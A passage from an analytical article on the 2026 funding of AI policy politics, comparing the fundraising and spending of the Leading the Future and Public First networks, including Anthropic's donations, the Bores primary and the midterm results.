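ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence, grew out of Conjecture, a London company that did alignment research. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, had worked on policy at Conjecture. Conjecture is a business whose investors expect a return, whereas a separate campaign can ask for donations. In 2026 ControlAI said it needed $50 million a year, more than six times MIRI's budget and two and a half times Williams's estimate of what all AI safety advocacy received in 2025. The figure reflects ControlAI's plans rather than donors' commitments.

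MIRI does not seem to have set up a lobbying affiliate. Its 2026 budget had no line for one, and MIRI did not mention one when it announced its new donations. An affiliate would have made sense if MIRI wanted to lobby heavily for a specific law or support candidates.

### Two election networks

Much larger sums went into two networks formed to influence the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First Action three months later to support candidates who favor AI safety rules. Each network has one super PAC that backs Democrats and another that backs Republicans.

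Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. The super PAC's own filing with federal election regulators showed $50.3 million, according to NOTUS (2026), a Washington news site. Nearly all of that came from four people who gave $12.5 million each: Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI; his wife, Anna; and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Two affiliated super PACs reported another $750,000 from outside the network.

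The remaining $74 million or so does not appear in the filings. Some of it probably went to the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors, and some may have been pledges. The network had $70 million in cash at the end of 2025 and had been involved in only two congressional races, so it seems unlikely that it had received $125 million and already spent the other $55 million.

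Later events make the second explanation more plausible. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). But Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted, according to Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026). By then, the network's announced total had passed $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* reported that the main super PAC's filings showed $75 million by the end of June.

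Public First Action's figures have a similar gap. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group said on June 30 it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Its three super PACs had reported raising only $12.9 million by about the same time, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in an online tracker of election money.

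| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Total it announced | Over $140M by April 2026 | Over $80M by June 2026 |
| Raised by super PACs, from filings | $75M (main super PAC only) | $12.9M (all three) |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25M each; the Brockmans, $25M together | Anthropic, $40M by July 2026 |

The two networks' totals are a poor measure of how much each could spend on elections. Leading the Future collected most of its known money directly through a super PAC, which could spend all of it on elections. Public First Action first raised money as a 501(c)(4), and its largest known donor did not allow its gifts to be used in elections.

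### Anthropic's part

Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action in February 2026. It said that "vast resources" had gone to political groups opposed to AI safeguards, and that few organized efforts were helping people who understood the stakes. In July the company gave another $20 million. Anthropic (2026) said in its second announcement that both gifts were only for public education and policy work, and that Public First Action could not use them to influence any candidate's election.

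Some of Anthropic's staff also gave their own money, which could go to campaigns. Citation Needed lists $3,154,900 from six people to the Public First super PACs by late June. Chief executive Dario Amodei gave $1 million, researcher Peter Lofgren gave $999,900, and alignment researcher Jan Leike gave $400,000.

Anthropic is the network's largest known donor, but most of the money came from other donors, contrary to Citation Needed's description of the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic. When Public First Action announced its $80 million, a person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million, which was at most a quarter of the total. Adding the July gift raises the total to about $100 million and Anthropic's share to 40%, or less if others also gave in July.

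Anthropic's gifts can affect elections despite the ban on using them for election spending. If Public First Action needs $20 million for polling, advertising about AI policy and meetings with officials, and Anthropic pays for all of it, the group can spend other donors' money on candidates. The gifts may also have raised the limit on that spending, because a 501(c)(4) cannot make elections its primary activity and can usually spend more on them if it spends more on education. This does not mean that Anthropic's own money went to campaigns, which would violate the conditions of the gifts.

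Critics suggest Anthropic backs policies that would help its own business. Anthropic (2026) replied in its February announcement that good regulation means more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. The policies it listed were transparency about how companies manage risks, export controls on AI chips, rules against AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks, and protection for state laws unless Congress passes stronger ones. In July it went further, saying governments should ultimately be able to slow or block the release of a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe.

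CAIP's model bill would also have let a government office block dangerous systems. But blocking a particular model's release is a much narrower measure than the worldwide halt MIRI wants, and Anthropic would be one of the first companies such a halt would stop. Funding for AI safety politics can therefore grow very quickly without much more becoming available to MIRI.

### One primary and a disappointing November

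The networks' largest fight was over a House seat in New York City. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary, and Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counted $21.3 million from both networks for and against Bores, which leaves $13.2 million from Public First's side.

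Other reports give higher figures for his supporters. Fortune (2026) reported $19 million, but that figure covered all the super PACs that backed him for his views on AI safety. Even the lowest figure exceeds the two gifts that more than doubled MIRI's reserves that year. The two networks together spent more on this primary than Williams thought all AI safety advocacy had received in 2025.

Bores, Public First's candidate, lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and then promised to pursue the same AI agenda, so Leading the Future did not prevent a supporter of regulation from winning. The primary may have been more important as a warning to politicians that sponsoring an AI safety law could bring $8 million of hostile advertising. They also saw that other donors would spend even more to defend them.

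After the primaries, both networks largely avoided close races. They had spent $50.7 million in primaries, but only 5% of the direct spending that Sledge analyzed went to contested general election races. Sledge published the analysis on October 29, so it doesn't cover the last few days of the campaign. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on races its candidates were unlikely to lose. This spending does little to change who wins, but it may earn the winner's goodwill.

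The results were poor for Leading the Future. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. AI super PACs on both sides had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, and Leading the Future had just over $20 million left.

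Public First overstated the outcome when it called it "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress, and in the closest races most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. By about June, 28% of Public First's own spending had gone to supporting Republican candidates and 67% to supporting Democrats. A Republican's defeat in November could reflect anger about AI or a bad year for the party, and the spending totals cannot separate the two.

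Still, the industry's money did not have the effect its donors must have hoped for. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Safety donors had a less ambitious goal. Several told Curi that they mainly wanted to stop industry spending from silencing candidates. By that standard they may have succeeded even where their candidates lost.

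### New donors or old ones?

Some of this money was clearly new to AI safety advocacy. Anthropic's $40 million was corporate money, and it is hard to imagine the company giving MIRI the same sum. The Guardrails Alliance, backed by technology workers, raised $11.7 million for a super PAC and a 501(c)(4). Its donors may include people who had never given to an alignment charity, though some technology workers supported MIRI from the start.

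Other donors already belonged to the field but had a new reason to give. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he started making political donations related to AI because of Leading the Future's early fundraising and campaigning. He had watched the cryptocurrency industry use its money to shape candidates' positions in 2024 and did not want AI companies to do the same. Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research also gave to political campaigns. These donors may have cut their charitable gifts to fund their political ones, or they may have given more in total.

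Public First Action's organizers attributed its $20 million surge in late June to a backlash against Leading the Future's attacks on candidates. If they were right, much of that money was a response to an opponent and would not otherwise have gone to research. Fundraisers have an obvious reason to describe a surge this way, but the timing fits, since the surge came around the New York primary.

By contrast, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund relied at least partly on an existing donor, Tallinn. AI safety organizations and individual donors had spent a total of $48 million on political races by mid-October. Nobody has published how much of it came from people who had previously funded research.

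The largest gap in the record concerns who funded Public First Action. By the end of June it had received about $60 million from donors other than Anthropic. Those donors could be new, or they could include people who already funded alignment research. If existing alignment donors gave most of the money, the campaign might have drawn tens of millions of dollars away from charities. Money from new donors would not have reduced those charities' funding.

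The super PACs' filings don't show who the original donors were, because much of the money appears to have come from Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that doesn't disclose its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticized the group for this. It noted that two nonprofits on the other side also hid their donors, but that only Public First Action was passing money on to super PACs.

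Secrecy about donors also makes it hard to judge conflicts of interest. The tracker lists $250,000 under Google DeepMind, apparently because it groups donors by employer, so employees of Anthropic's rivals may also have helped fund the campaign. Anthropic's interests would carry more weight than its own $40 million suggests if the undisclosed money included several more large gifts from its shareholders, and less if it came from thousands of worried voters giving small amounts.

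Public First Action will have to report its total income for 2026 to the IRS, but it does not have to name its donors publicly.
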